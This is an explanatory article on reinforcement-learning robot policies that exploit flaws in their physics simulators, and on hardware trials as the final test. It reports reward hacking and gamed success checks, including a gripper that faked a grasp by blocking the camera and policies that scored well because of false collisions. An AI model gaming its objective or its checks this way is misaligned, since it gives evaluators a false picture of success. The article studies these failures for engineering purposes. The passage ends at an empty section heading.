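# Hardware trials as the final test for robot policies that exploit their simulators

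## How a simulation-trained policy comes to exploit its simulator

A robot policy is a learned function, now usually a neural network, that maps the robot's observations to its actions many times a second. Engineers often train policies by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which a numerical score, the reward, measures how well each attempt went. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that receives positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Over many attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions with high reward become more likely. The return is the sum of the rewards in one run, with later rewards usually counting for less, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

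Most of this trial and error takes place in a physics simulator, a program that computes how a robot and its surroundings move. At each step it takes the current positions, velocities and motor commands, calculates the forces (including those where a foot meets the floor) and advances everything by a few milliseconds. Shehata (2026), in *From Festival Video to the Stage*, trained a humanoid robot this way to perform a 43-second festival dance. His simulator used 5-millisecond steps, the policy issued 50 commands a second, and 2,048 copies of the robot practised in parallel on one consumer graphics card. Together, the copies practised about 13 minutes of dancing for each second of computing, based on the lower end of the speed he reports, about 40,000 policy steps a second.

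A physical robot moves only in real time, costs money, and needs someone standing next to it. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) adds that an experiment can be repeated exactly in simulation but not on a real robot. Learning directly on hardware is still possible. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) describe a small four-legged robot that learned to walk from scratch in about an hour, but they had given it oversized motors and joint limits that rule out self-collision so that it could survive its own random movements. They expect more complex robots to need substantially more effort.

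Simulators are fast partly because they simplify. Most treat a robot's links as perfectly rigid, and they replace the deforming, sticking and slipping of real contact with points, simplified friction laws or spring-and-damper models. A policy may therefore behave differently on the physical robot than it did in simulation. This difference is the reality gap, though Aljalbout and colleagues use the term for the mismatch between the simulated and real environments and call the resulting difference in a policy's return the performance gap. They also point out that a robust policy can succeed despite this mismatch.

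Some flaws in a simulator become dangerous because training tries an enormous number of behaviours and keeps those with high returns, whether the returns come from sound physics or from a mistake. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) studies a robotic fish whose simulator took its coefficients from swimming motions of moderate size and speed, and left out effects such as the unsteady shedding of vortices. A policy with direct control of the motor settled on a rapid oscillation that the real motor does not reproduce. The paper argues that beyond the range where the model holds, "anything the model cannot penalize is free reward". It presents this as an interpretation that its experiments do not prove, and nobody ran that policy on the fish. Neural-network simulators trained on recordings have the same weakness. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) traces one case to recordings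 of flawless walking, from which the network could not learn what a fall looks like.

### Four failures that look alike on the robot

When a policy that did well in simulation fails on hardware, the visible result is a fall or a stuck arm. The failure can have at least four different causes, and each needs a different fix.

A simulator exploit is behaviour whose simulated score would fall if an error in the simulator were fixed. In early experiments with the Open Ant, Lupu and colleagues obtained policies that jittered the robot's feet at high speed. The simulated robot moved forward and collected high reward, but the physical robot could not reproduce the motion. The team then sent rapid commands to the simulated legs to see whether the body slid along the ground, and changed the softness and damping of the simulated contact so that it stopped sliding. Another example is virtual robots sliding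 along walls in Habitat, a navigation simulator.

A reward exploit is behaviour that scores well without doing what the designers intended, and would still do so if the physics were correct. The collection by Dharna and colleagues includes a robot gripper that only appeared to grasp an object, because it had placed itself between the object and the camera. A perfect simulator would not have prevented this, since the mistake lay in how people judged the grasp. Some reward exploits are easy to blame on the simulator. *Physical AI* (2026) mentions a success check that counts a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture. The simulated physics may be correct in that case, and the fault is then in the check, which measures only depth.

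With an ordinary model error, the simulator is wrong but the policy gains no reward from the mistake. *Into My Arms* (2026) describes AIREC, a robot that moved a mannequin from a bed to a chair. The simulation assumed an ideal control law at each joint, but the real robot runs a cascade of controllers whose exact equation the researchers did not know. The real torques and joint positions differed from the simulated ones, and the gap grew with joint speed, so the team replayed the motions at a third of the training frequency. Nothing suggests that the trained motion had earned its reward from the mismatch.

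A deployment fault is a software or interface error between the trained policy and the robot. One of Shehata's dance policies was excellent in simulation, but on the robot it produced trembling, veering and falls, with no error message. The exported file contained the right network, but the training software had written wrong values into the file's settings for the physical robot, such as the stiffness and damping of each joint. Shehata attributes the fault to random variation of physical parameters that was meant only for training but leaked into the file. Repairing the file took seconds and required no retraining.

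No sharp line separates exploits from ordinary model errors. Correcting any flaw that makes a policy fail on the robot would also lower its simulated score, so it is more useful to ask whether training favoured the behaviour because of the flaw. For example, simulators rarely model the battery. As Aljalbout and colleagues explain, its voltage drops under load, and the joints then deliver less torque than in simulation. For a policy that walks gently, this is an ordinary error of little consequence. But if training preferred a leap to a walk only because simulated motors never weaken, the leap exploits the same omission.

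*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formalizes this intuition by defining a simulator as exploitable if there are two policies such that the first has a higher expected return in the simulator and the second has a higher one in reality. An error that lowers every return but preserves the ranking does not count, because it would not lead anyone to choose the wrong policy. Replacing the two sets of physics with two reward functions gives an established definition of reward hacking, the more common name for reward exploits. The paper shows that every case of exploitable physics can be rewritten as reward hacking under the true physics, with a suitably constructed second reward, but that not every case of reward hacking can be rewritten as exploitable physics.

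It also proves that, in worlds with finitely many states and actions, exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. The proof guarantees only that a reversed pair exists somewhere. The reversal may be small, and training may not end up there.

A policy that beats another in simulation sometimes does worse on hardware. Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 policies for the Open Ant in simulation, picked ten with simulated speeds spaced evenly from 13 to 23 centimetres a second, and ran each on the physical robot for ten minutes. All ten moved in the right direction, but the fastest in simulation came sixth on the robot, so choosing by simulated speed alone would have passed over five better policies. Part of the change in ranking may be noise, because each policy was evaluated only once and cables sometimes caught the robot's legs.

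### Why the winning score is too high

Choosing the policy with the highest simulated score from a large pool introduces a bias, even when the simulator's errors average out to zero. This simulation optimization bias is the amount by which the policy's simulated score overstates its expected performance because training selected the policy on that score. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) derives the bias for a simulator whose physical parameters are uncertain.

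Write ξ for one setting of the simulator, that is, one choice of masses, friction coefficients, delays and so on, drawn at random from some distribution. J(θ, ξ) is the expected return of the policy with parameters θ in that setting, and J(θ) is its average over all settings. Nobody can compute an average over infinitely many settings, so training works with n sampled ones:

Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) · [J(θ, ξ₁) + … + J(θ, ξₙ)]

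For a single policy, fixed in advance, this estimate is right on average. The trouble begins with the maximum. In any given sample, the best score is at least as high as the score of any particular policy θ. Averaged over all possible samples, the best score is therefore at least J(θ). Since this is true of every θ, it is true of the policy with the highest J, and so

E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ) ≥ 0,

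where E stands for the average over samples and both maxima run over all policies. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average; taking a maximum is convex. The left-hand side is the simulation optimization bias. Muratore and colleagues describe it as always positive, though strictly it can be zero, for instance when the same policy wins in every sample.

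Small numbers make the effect plain. Suppose all candidate policies have a true return of 10, and one simulator setting puts each score off by +2 or −2 with equal chance, independently of the others. With two candidates, at least one scores 12 in three cases out of four, and in the remaining case both score 8. The better score averages

¾ · 12 + ¼ · 8 = 11.

With ten candidates, all of them score 8 in only one of 1,024 cases, and the best score averages 11.996. The winner's true return is always 10, so the bias is almost 2, compared with 1 in the first case. This bias arises even though the simulator's score for each candidate is right on average. Usually, 2 points of the winner's score come from simulator error, which makes it a mild simulator exploit, though its movements may look normal.

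Averaging over more settings reduces the overstatement. If each of the two candidates gets the average of two independent settings, the better score averages 10.75 instead of 11. Muratore and colleagues prove that, in general, the expected winning score cannot rise as n grows. The formula compares the winning score with the best expected return that any policy could reach, but a policy that won on a lucky sample may fall short of that best. They treat this shortfall separately and call it the optimality gap. Because the gap adds to the overstatement, the formula gives a lower bound on how far the winning score overstates the winner's expected return. In the example the gap is zero, because all candidates are equally good.

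Domain randomization trains a policy across many randomly varied simulator settings so that it does not depend on any one of them. A behaviour that raises reward at only one value of friction or mass loses most of its advantage when reward is averaged across settings.

The same paper tested this on two balancing machines, one that tilts a plate to centre a ball and one that moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Policies trained on a single nominal setting solved both tasks in simulation. On the hardware, where each policy had 40 runs with the ball and 10 with the pole, they failed in all but 2 runs with the ball and in every run with the pole, while policies from randomized training succeeded in most cases. These results are good evidence for randomization but weaker evidence of exploitation, because the researchers suspected a wrong friction value in the ball machine and worn plastic gearing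 in the other, and either could be an ordinary model error. The main alternative to randomization is system identification, which fits one simulator more closely to the robot. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (Muratore, Eilers and colleagues, 2020) warns that this can yield policies that transfer less well, especially if the model leaves out some physical effect.

The inequality covers only the error from using a finite sample of simulator settings. Its "true" return is an average over simulators, not a measurement on the robot, so simulation alone can miss an exploit that works in every setting. If every setting in the example instead added 2 points to one candidate and scored the others correctly, that candidate would score 12 in each sample and 12 on average over all settings. The formula would give a bias of zero, but the candidate would still return 10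 on the robot. The jittering Open Ant could easily have been such a case. If the team had varied mass and friction a thousand times while keeping the same faulty contact model, the jitter might have raised the return in all thousand versions.

The training method in the 2019 paper runs until a statistical bound on the optimality gap falls below a chosen threshold. The bound holds only if the distribution of simulated settings covers the target, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can guarantee this coverage for a real robot.

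## The case for a hardware trial as the final test

If every version of a simulator contains the same mistake, more simulation will not expose a policy that profits from it. The case for testing on the physical robot starts from this limit. A hardware trial is a run of the policy on the robot under stated conditions, with a stated criterion of success. The argument for it has three premises:

1. Training selects for those simulator errors that favour the policy.
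2. A check run in simulation can catch only a flaw that someone anticipated, or one that the checking simulator does not share.
3. The physical robot shares none of the simulator's errors.

Only a hardware trial can show that a policy's score does not depend on the simulator's errors. Suppose a policy walks fast in a simulation where the floor grips the robot's feet too firmly. If the speed depends on the extra grip, the robot will slip or slow down on a real floor. If the robot walks as fast as it did in simulation, the speed probably did not depend on the extra grip, unless some other difference made up for its loss.

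Calling the trial "final" can mean that it is necessary, that passing it is sufficient for deployment, or that it comes last. The premises support only the first meaning. A policy that passes may still have other faults, and the argument doesn't require engineers to wait until training ends before using the robot.

### From Brooks's warning to trials during the search

The argument predates today's reinforcement learning. In the early 1990s, researchers in evolutionary robotics began to breed robot controllers. A program scored a population of controllers, copied the better ones with random changes, and repeated this over many generations. Scoring every candidate on a robot took too long, so the field expected to work largely in simulation. In *Artificial Life and Real Robots*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1992) thought it nearly certain that programs that worked well on simulated robots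 would fail completely on real ones. He argued that real sensors give fuzzy or plainly wrong readings, and that it is "very hard to simulate the actual dynamics of the real world".

Brooks's warning would apply even to a hand-written program. In *Noise and the reality gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) showed that selection adds to the problem. They simulated the Khepera, a round two-wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres across, using measurements of its motors and light sensors. In this simulation, they evolved small neural networks to avoid obstacles or to drive towards a lamp. They ran it with no random noise, with the amount measured on the real robot, or with twice that amount. Five evolutionary runs for each task and noise level gave 30 controllers, which the researchers loaded onto the robot.

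Each controller received a mark out of ten for how closely its real behaviour matched its simulated behaviour. For obstacle avoidance, the average was 6.2 without noise, 8.0 with the measured noise and 6.8 with double noise. For light seeking, the averages in the same three conditions were 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4. The marks were subjective, and each average covers only five controllers.

One controller evolved without noise circled the simulated arena endlessly by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. The real Khepera never turns by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off this circuit and hit things because the network was blind on one side. A controller evolved with double noise failed because it depended on the extra noise. When it faced the lamp directly, its two light sensors were lit too weakly to drive the wheels. In simulation, the exaggerated noise occasionally raised both readings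 enough to send the robot forward. The real robot, with less noise, jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall. Domain randomization carries the same risk, because extra randomness can hide a simulator's errors but also give a policy something new to depend on.

Jakobi and colleagues concluded that, with careful measurement and the right amount of noise, controllers evolved in simulation could behave almost identically on the Khepera robot. They acknowledged that the Khepera is far easier to simulate than most robots, and expected their approach to become less feasible as a robot's interactions with its surroundings grew more complex. For those cases they still favoured evolution on real hardware. They described earlier Khepera experiments by other researchers in which controllers transferred badly but recovered after a few more generations on the physical robot.

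Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux made real trials part of the search. Their transferability approach, described in *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013), makes the optimization algorithm account for the simulation's limits. The algorithm scores candidates in simulation but occasionally runs one on the robot and measures how far the real behaviour departs from the simulated one. It uses these few comparisons to fit a transferability function, a statistical model that takes a description of a candidate and predicts how well its simulated behaviour will match reality. The search then tries to improve both performance in simulation and predicted transferability. New trials refine the model, and they are most useful when they test behaviours unlike those already tried.

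One gait might cover 120 centimetres in simulation but resemble gaits that transferred poorly to the robot, while another covers 80 centimetres and resembles gaits that transferred well. A search for distance alone would discard the slower gait. If transferability is a second objective, the search keeps both because neither is better on both objectives, and the engineers can choose the one likely to work on the robot.

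*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) used the approach to build a collection of walking gaits for one robot, and Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues applied it to DARwIn-OP, a small humanoid, in *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*. In both, trials on the robot guided the search long before there was a finished controller to test. A trial at the end is still worthwhile because the transferability function is based on only a handful of trials. A search that maximizes its prediction can end up with controllers for which that prediction is too high, just as it can end up with controllers that perform better in simulation than on the robot.

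### Why favourable errors survive training

The same selection appears in current work on robot arms. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) describes policies trained by reinforcement learning to place a can beside a pot. When the can was on the left, the robot should have used its left arm, but in some of these scenes it repeated a right-arm motion it had already learned and hit the pot, which was in the way. The simulated collision threw the pot unrealistically far, leaving the pot and can in positions that passed the automatic success check. On the physical robot, the same collision moved the pot much less, and the motion often failed the task.

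The paper compared three training methods in 25 hardware trials each, and counted only runs in which the robot moved the can without shoving the pot. The method designed to favour clean execution succeeded six times, and the others succeeded four times and twice. Those numbers are too close to rank the methods, but they show that success in simulation could be poor evidence of success on hardware. The simulator only partly explains the failed shoves, because the real robot's safety limits also held back its motors.

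Simulator errors can also count against a policy. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested more than ten models on five simulated benchmarks and found many episodes in which the policy had put the object in place before the simulator threw it out. The physics solver had detected a false overlap between the object and another one and removed all of the overlap in one step, which launched the object at several metres a second. Even the benchmarks' scripted demonstrations failed this way.

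Simulator errors that penalize a policy do not cancel out those that favour it. Training moves the policy away from behaviour that an error penalizes, so that error soon stops affecting the policy, while behaviour that an error rewards becomes more common. This is also why the simulation optimization bias arises even when errors average zero.

### What simulated checks catch

Software can detect some of these errors without a robot. Zhou and colleagues' auditing tool, SimuGuard, records the simulation at every physics step and flags any object that starts moving at a contact faster than the robot's touch or gravity could cause. It then replays the episode exactly and reruns it with one solver setting changed, to check whether a false contact caused the motion. This works well for a flaw that someone has already described. A floor with slightly too much friction would not trigger the rule,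 because it would not make objects suddenly start moving.

Engineers can also run the policy in a second simulator. If the behaviour depends on how the first simulator resolves collisions, it may fail in one that resolves them differently. The check is weaker for simplifications that both simulators share. If neither models the battery, for instance, the policy could perform a leap in both that no real battery could power.

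A simulated test can also mislead for reasons unrelated to physics. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) gives an example from a simulated humanoid. To measure the robot's balance, the test script reset many simulated copies together, let them walk for a fixed time, pushed them all at once and counted the falls. A sideways push of 0.5 metres a second knocked over 88% of the robots, while a push of 2.0 metres a second from the same side knocked over only 50%. The study is unreviewed, has a single author and was done entirely in simulation, with one random seed for training.

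The cause was timing. Because all copies had started together, the push reached every robot at the same point in its stride, and a robot with one foot in the air may be much easier to topple than one with both feet down. Let φ be the point in the stride at which the push arrives, P the duration of one stride cycle, and p(φ) the chance of a fall at that point. The test was meant to estimate the average over the whole cycle,

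p̄ = (1/P) ∫₀ᴾ p(φ) dφ,

but with synchronized robots it estimated p(φ₀), the chance of a fall at one shared point φ₀. Increasing the number of robots from 32 to 32,000 would only measure p(φ₀) more precisely. When Bora drew a separate random push time for each robot, from a window longer than one step cycle, the odd result disappeared. Pooled over four directions, fall rates now rose with the strength of the push, from 3% to 47% for walking robots and from 10% to 62% for standing ones.

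Bora's result is good evidence that a large simulated test can give a precise but wrong answer. It only partly supports the case for hardware, though, because the simulated physics didn't cause the mistake and Bora corrected it without using a robot. Someone who always shoves a real robot three seconds after it sets off could make the same mistake. Running a test on hardware removes the simulator's errors, but not flaws in the test's design.

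### Hard cases for a passed or failed trial

A reward exploit that works under real physics can pass a hardware trial. At one stage of Bora's training, the reward for walking on rough ground contained no term for the waist joint. The waist turned to its 45-degree limit and stayed there at every step. In the logs, this policy had a higher reward than the corrected one (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (in 2.8% of cases against 5.3%). Nobody tried it on a physical robot, but walking with a twisted waist does not obviously depend on errors in the simulator's physics. The policy could well have passed a trial that counted only falls, and might even have scored better than the corrected one.

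The remedy is a better criterion or a person watching the robot. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that automatic judges are still a weak substitute for a person. In one benchmark it cites, the best of thirteen vision-language models judged whether a manipulation attempt had succeeded with a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5.

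A hardware trial can also miss an exploit that only some conditions trigger. If a policy relies on excessive simulated grip only when it walks downhill, any number of trials on a level floor will go well. One of Bora's policies, though not an exploit, shows how easily a test can miss a whole class of conditions. It had trained with the arms fixed at rest, and it fell within about two seconds when an arm was held out sideways. In another test, the script looked for the strongest push that caused no falls in at least one direction, so it reported a clean result even though 38% of the robots were falling when pushed from elsewhere. A pass on hardware likewise covers only the conditions that someone tried, however often they are repeated.

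The robot that passed may also differ from the robots that go into service. Aljalbout and colleagues describe how friction and repeated use change a robot's stiffness and add play to its joints. Temperature and age also affect its battery, and two units from the same production line can differ from the start. A policy that needs nearly all the torque of a new motor may pass on the test robot and fail on a worn one. The test robot is therefore a model of the deployed robots, usually far more accurate than the simulator but still imperfect. The trial's equipment can add another error, for instance when a gantry meant to catch the robot also steadies it.

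Failed trials can mislead too, because a policy may fail for reasons unrelated to an exploit. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) ran matching tasks in simulation and on a small robot arm. A model called GR00T N1.7 put a single object in a bin in all nine simulated episodes but in only three of nine real ones. Low success on the bin tasks was largely due to the real plastic bin, which was much lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock out of position. The result doesn't suggest that training had favoured a behaviour because the simulated bin was heavy. Shehata's trembling dance robot, which had a corrupted settings file, would also have looked as if its policy exploited the simulator. The success criterion can be at fault as well. Li and colleagues cite an analysis in which about a quarter of failed episodes involved a condition missing from the robot's instructions or a check that contradicted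 them.

These cases are evidence against treating a hardware trial as sufficient. They also show that success and failure in a trial provide different information. If the robot does what the simulation predicted, that is direct evidence against a simulator exploit in the conditions tested. If it fails, the engineers know that something is wrong with the combination of policy, robot and test, but they still have to find out what.

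### The case for relying on a validated simulator

The most serious objection to the argument is that a team can find simulator errors by comparing the simulator with reality before a particular policy exists, so a hardware trial of that policy is not the only way to find them. The team can measure its robot, correct the simulator, confirm that it predicts new recordings and then use it to judge hundreds of policies. The verdict on each policy would still rest on hardware evidence, but the team would have collected that evidence in advance.

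*Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) reports that, after extensive system identification, policies trained in its simulator transferred reliably to the robot without further training on it. The simulator reproduces the closed loops in the robot's linkages and uses the same controller gains as the real machine, and the team checked it against hardware. Other simulators have proved useful for comparing policies even when their success rates were wrong. In *SimFoundry* (2026), for example, simulated and real success rates had correlations of about 0.88 to 0.92 on three of the tasks (stacking dishware, storing a marker and throwing away trash).

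A validated simulator can also test a policy in more conditions than hardware trials can. It can put the policy through thousands of slopes, pushes and motor faults, including some that would wreck a robot, and repeat any of them exactly after the policy changes. For the policy that slips only when walking downhill, a simulator with accurate friction would be a better test than twenty real runs on a level floor. If a team could use only one of the two, the simulator might well prevent more failures in service.

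Validating a simulator against the robot shows only that it was right about the behaviours compared, and training may produce different ones. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* found that learned simulators could predict held-out recordings accurately and still be useless for training policies. Even within familiar tasks, the remaining errors may favour the policy. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) replayed real runs in simulation and found good agreement overall, but in packing a soft toy, false successes outnumbered false failures. Li and colleagues observe that researchers rarely measure whether each pass in a simulator carries over to the robot. They call for checks that remain trustworthy "under search", which is harder than being right on average because a search can settle on the cases where the check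 is wrong.

Whether a new policy needs its own hardware trial therefore depends on how far it departs from behaviour that the team has already compared with the robot. The argument by premises shows that some hardware evidence must cover the policy's behaviour, but not that every policy needs its own trial. A trial is still the most direct way to find out whether the older evidence applies. A team that slightly adjusts the reward for a walking policy could reasonably rely on a simulator that predicted its last twenty walking policies well. But if the new policy has learned to jump, those twenty comparisons provide very little evidence about how the robot will land.

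## Failures that appeared only on the robot

The wall-sliding robots in Habitat are among the best-documented simulator exploits because Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) ran the same policies in a real room and in a digital copy of it. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, they wanted to know whether a policy that beats another in simulation will also beat it on a robot.

In their task, point-goal navigation, a robot starts in a place it has never seen and receives the direction and distance to a goal. At each step it can turn left or right by 30 degrees, drive forward 25 centimetres, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 200 steps. The team trained nine policies by reinforcement learning in scanned buildings. Some policies used colour images, some used a depth camera, and some used depth that another network had estimated from colour. Three trained in a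 simulator with sliding, and six in one without it.

For the comparison, the team placed cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, in three layouts of increasing difficulty. They scanned each layout with a 3D camera and loaded the scan into the Habitat simulator. LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, then drove five legs between marked points in each layout, three times for each of the nine policies. The 405 real runs took about six minutes each, or 40.5 hours in total, with a person watching throughout. The matching tests in simulation took less than a minute.

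The team scored each policy by its success rate and by success weighted by path length (SPL), which also rewards short routes:

SPL = (1/N) · Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of runs, Sᵢ is 1 if run i succeeded and 0 if it failed, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest possible path, and pᵢ is the length of the path the robot took. A robot that reaches the goal by a path twice as long as the shortest one scores 0.5 for that run.

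### The sim-vs-real correlation coefficient

To compare the two sets of scores, Kadian and colleagues introduced the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC). It is the Pearson correlation, over a set of policies, between simulated and real performance. If policy i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ on the robot, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all policies, then

SRCC = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²].

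A value near 1 means that policies' scores on the robot rise roughly linearly with their scores in simulation, while a value near 0 means that simulated scores are of little use for predicting how policies will compare on the robot.

The SRCC does not depend on how high the scores are. If three policies succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of simulated runs but only 50%, 40% and 30% of real ones, the SRCC is exactly 1, even though every simulated success rate is 40 percentage points too high. Such a simulator would be useful for choosing a policy but a poor guide to whether that policy is safe to deploy.

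The team first tested the policies with the settings of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a navigation competition held entirely in simulation. The SRCC was 0.60 for SPL and only 0.18 for success. Nine of the 36 pairs of policies changed order between simulation and reality when ranked by SPL. Almost every policy succeeded in nearly all its simulated runs, while success rates on the robot varied widely. The small variation in simulated success rates partly explains the low SRCC for success.

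While investigating the poor correlation, the team found that a simulated robot that drove into a wall at an angle slid along it instead of stopping. Characters in many video games slide this way because it makes steering smoother for human players. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line between the robot's start and end points, even if that line cut through an obstacle. A policy could therefore get around a corner by pressing against it, and the simulator would record an impossibly short path. The real robot has bump sensors that stop it on contact.

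The team then tested the same nine policies with sliding on and off, and with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. SRCC was highest with sliding off and no movement error, rising from 0.60 to 0.875 for SPL and from 0.18 to 0.844 for success. The number of reversed pairs fell from nine to five. The diagnosis is convincing because the challenge settings also had no movement error, so the two tests differed only in sliding.

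### How much the sliding cost

Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world, but the failures they measured were milder. Each cell below gives a policy's SPL in the simulated copy of the room under the challenge settings, then its SPL on the robot.

| Input | Trained with sliding, no movement error | Trained without sliding, half the measured error | Trained without sliding, full measured error |
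|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera | 0.70 → 0.64 | 0.64 → 0.59 | 0.81 → 0.74 |
| Depth estimated from colour | 0.80 → 0.58 | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.75 → 0.66 |
| Colour | 0.80 → 0.61 | 0.50 → 0.33 | 0.69 → 0.44 |

On the robot, the three policies trained with sliding scored between 0.58 and 0.64 and averaged 0.61, while the other six averaged 0.55. Among the policies that used colour images, the one trained with sliding did best by a wide margin. Some runs may well have ended with the robot stuck against a box, but training with sliding did not ruin the policies in this room.

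The simulated scores of the policies trained with sliding were less trustworthy. The challenge settings overstated their SPL by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.08 for the other policies. This comparison is uncertain because every policy trained with sliding had also trained without movement error, and every policy trained without sliding had trained with some, so the experiment can't separate the effects of sliding and movement error. A policy trained with neither would have helped.

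Sliding also raised the scores of policies that had never trained with it. The colour policy trained with the full movement error scored 0.69 in the simulated room with sliding on and 0.42 with it off. It had no chance to learn to exploit sliding, so sliding must have made its collisions less damaging to its score. This simulator flaw therefore affected testing as well as training.

The room may also have been unusually easy to navigate, since its only obstacles were cardboard boxes. The team also ran the policies in simulated copies of real buildings full of furniture. There, switching sliding off lowered the SPL of the sliding-trained policies by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.17 for the others. Having learned to slide might therefore hurt a robot's performance more in a cluttered home, but the team didn't test the LoCoBot in one.

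The depth policy trained with the full movement error scored highest both in the flawed simulator, with 0.81, and on the robot, with 0.74. But two sliding-trained policies scored within 0.01 of it in simulation, and they were 0.13 and 0.16 behind on the robot. A slightly luckier simulated run for either of them would have ranked the wrong policy first.

The improved SRCC is probably also too high. The team picked the best of 22 simulator settings and reported its SRCC on the same nine policies they had used to pick it, which inflates the figure for the same reason that simulation optimization bias inflates a winning policy's score. Nine policies is also a small sample. If they were drawn at random, the usual 95% interval around 0.844 would run from about 0.41 to 0.97. The benefit of switching off sliding is unlikely to be a fluke, because real robots do stop at walls. It is harder to justify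 setting movement error to zero, since real wheels always slip a little, and Kadian and colleagues suspect that their model of the error was wrong. Testing the chosen setting on new policies would show how much of the improvement remains.

The scans also affected the SRCC, which fell by 23% when the team deleted 5% of the triangles in the simulated room.

### A reward chosen in simulation alone

In the sliding case, training rewarded particular movements. Engineers can also search for a good reward function, judging each candidate by how well the policy trained with it performs in simulation. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested a policy from such a search on a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot.

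The work started from Eureka, an earlier method in which a language model writes several reward functions as code and a policy trains on each one in simulation. The language model then uses the policies' scores to write improved reward functions, and the process repeats. The task was to run forward at 2 metres a second. On a real five-metre track, the policy from Eureka covered no distance, while a policy trained with a reward and randomization settings designed by people averaged 1.32 metres a second.

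Ma and colleagues explain that a robot can often raise its simulated score by straining its motors or moving unnaturally. Reward functions that penalize such behaviour then lose out to those that don't. Their own method, DrEureka, adds safety instructions to the language model's task: keep the torso steady, move the legs smoothly and stay away from the joint limits. The resulting reward for each step was

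R = e^(−|v − 2|) · e^(−5|h − 0.34|) · e^(−5g) · L · e^(−0.1d),

where v is the forward speed, h the height of the torso in metres, and g a measure of how far the torso tilts. L is 1 if every joint is within its limits and 0 otherwise, and d is the size of the change in the policy's commands since the previous step. Because the terms multiply, speed can't make up for a broken rule. A robot running at exactly 2 metres a second earns nothing for a step in which one joint exceeds its limit.

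The language model also chose ranges for domain randomization. Ma and colleagues trained policies with 16 of these choices. On the robot, the policies averaged 1.66 metres a second, and the best reached 1.83.

The reward probably mattered more than the randomization. Eureka's policy was trained without randomization and failed to move forward, but a policy trained with the safer reward, also without randomization, ran at 1.21 metres a second. The lack of randomization therefore can't by itself explain why Eureka's policy failed.

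It is less clear whether this was a simulator exploit. If straining the motors scored well only because simulated motors never overheat or cut out, the policy exploited a simulator error. But if the simulated motors were accurate enough and the reward didn't favor gentle movement, the policy exploited the reward. The experiment doesn't show which happened, because nobody rescored the same policy with a corrected motor model.

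The same paper reports a more dramatic failure, which readers could easily mistake for a failure of DrEureka itself. Normally, before the language model chose its randomization ranges, the team took a policy that already worked, changed one physical parameter at a time in simulation, and gave the model the range of values over which the policy kept working. In one comparison, they withheld these ranges and gave the model only the parameters' names. In another, they gave the model the whole range they had searched, which included changes to gravity large enough to cancel it.

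In each comparison, domain randomization, which should protect against simulator errors, produced 16 policies, and 15 of them moved in a jerky and dangerous way on the real Go1. Many immediately triggered the protection that cuts power to the motors. The team counted the speed of all 15 as 0 metres a second. Judging by the reported averages, the one policy left in each group ran at about 1.3 or 1.4 metres a second.

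Ma and colleagues had not been able to identify the bad policies in advance from simulated scores. Each policy had trained on its own range of simulated worlds, and some ranges were harder than others, so they did not consider the scores comparable. They ran all the policies on the robot instead. Because they picked the best policy by its hardware score, the average of 1.66 is a better guide than the best result of 1.83 to how another policy from DrEureka would perform.

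A policy trained over the full guided ranges, including friction coefficients from 0 to 10, had a milder problem. It ran at 1.43 metres a second, but readings from the robot's hips showed that it used more force than policies trained on narrower ranges. Ma and colleagues say the very wide ranges, especially for friction, taught it to push too hard.

### A large contact error that did little harm

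An inaccurate simulator doesn't always lead to failure. Ma and colleagues also trained the Go1 to balance and walk on a yoga ball. The simulator modeled the ball as rigid, while the real one was hollow, bouncy and soft. This looks like a serious error for a task that depends on the contact between feet and ball.

Yet the robot stayed on the real ball for 15.4 seconds on average, compared with 10.7 seconds in simulation. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the random pushes and wide range of physical settings in their simulated tests. The policy had been trained in conditions that were inaccurate in detail but often harder than those in the laboratory. The real robot also had a loose strap connecting it to a person who could support it if it fell. It later walked on the ball outdoors for more than four minutes, over grass and wooden bridges, even as the ball lost air.

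The yoga ball case differs from the can and pot in *Prism-GRPO*, where the policy succeeded because a simulated collision threw the pot too far. The error about the ball was arguably bigger, but nothing suggests that the policy gained from it. Engineers therefore can't determine whether a policy depends on a contact model's error by measuring the size of that error.

### A drone that failed although its flight matched the simulation

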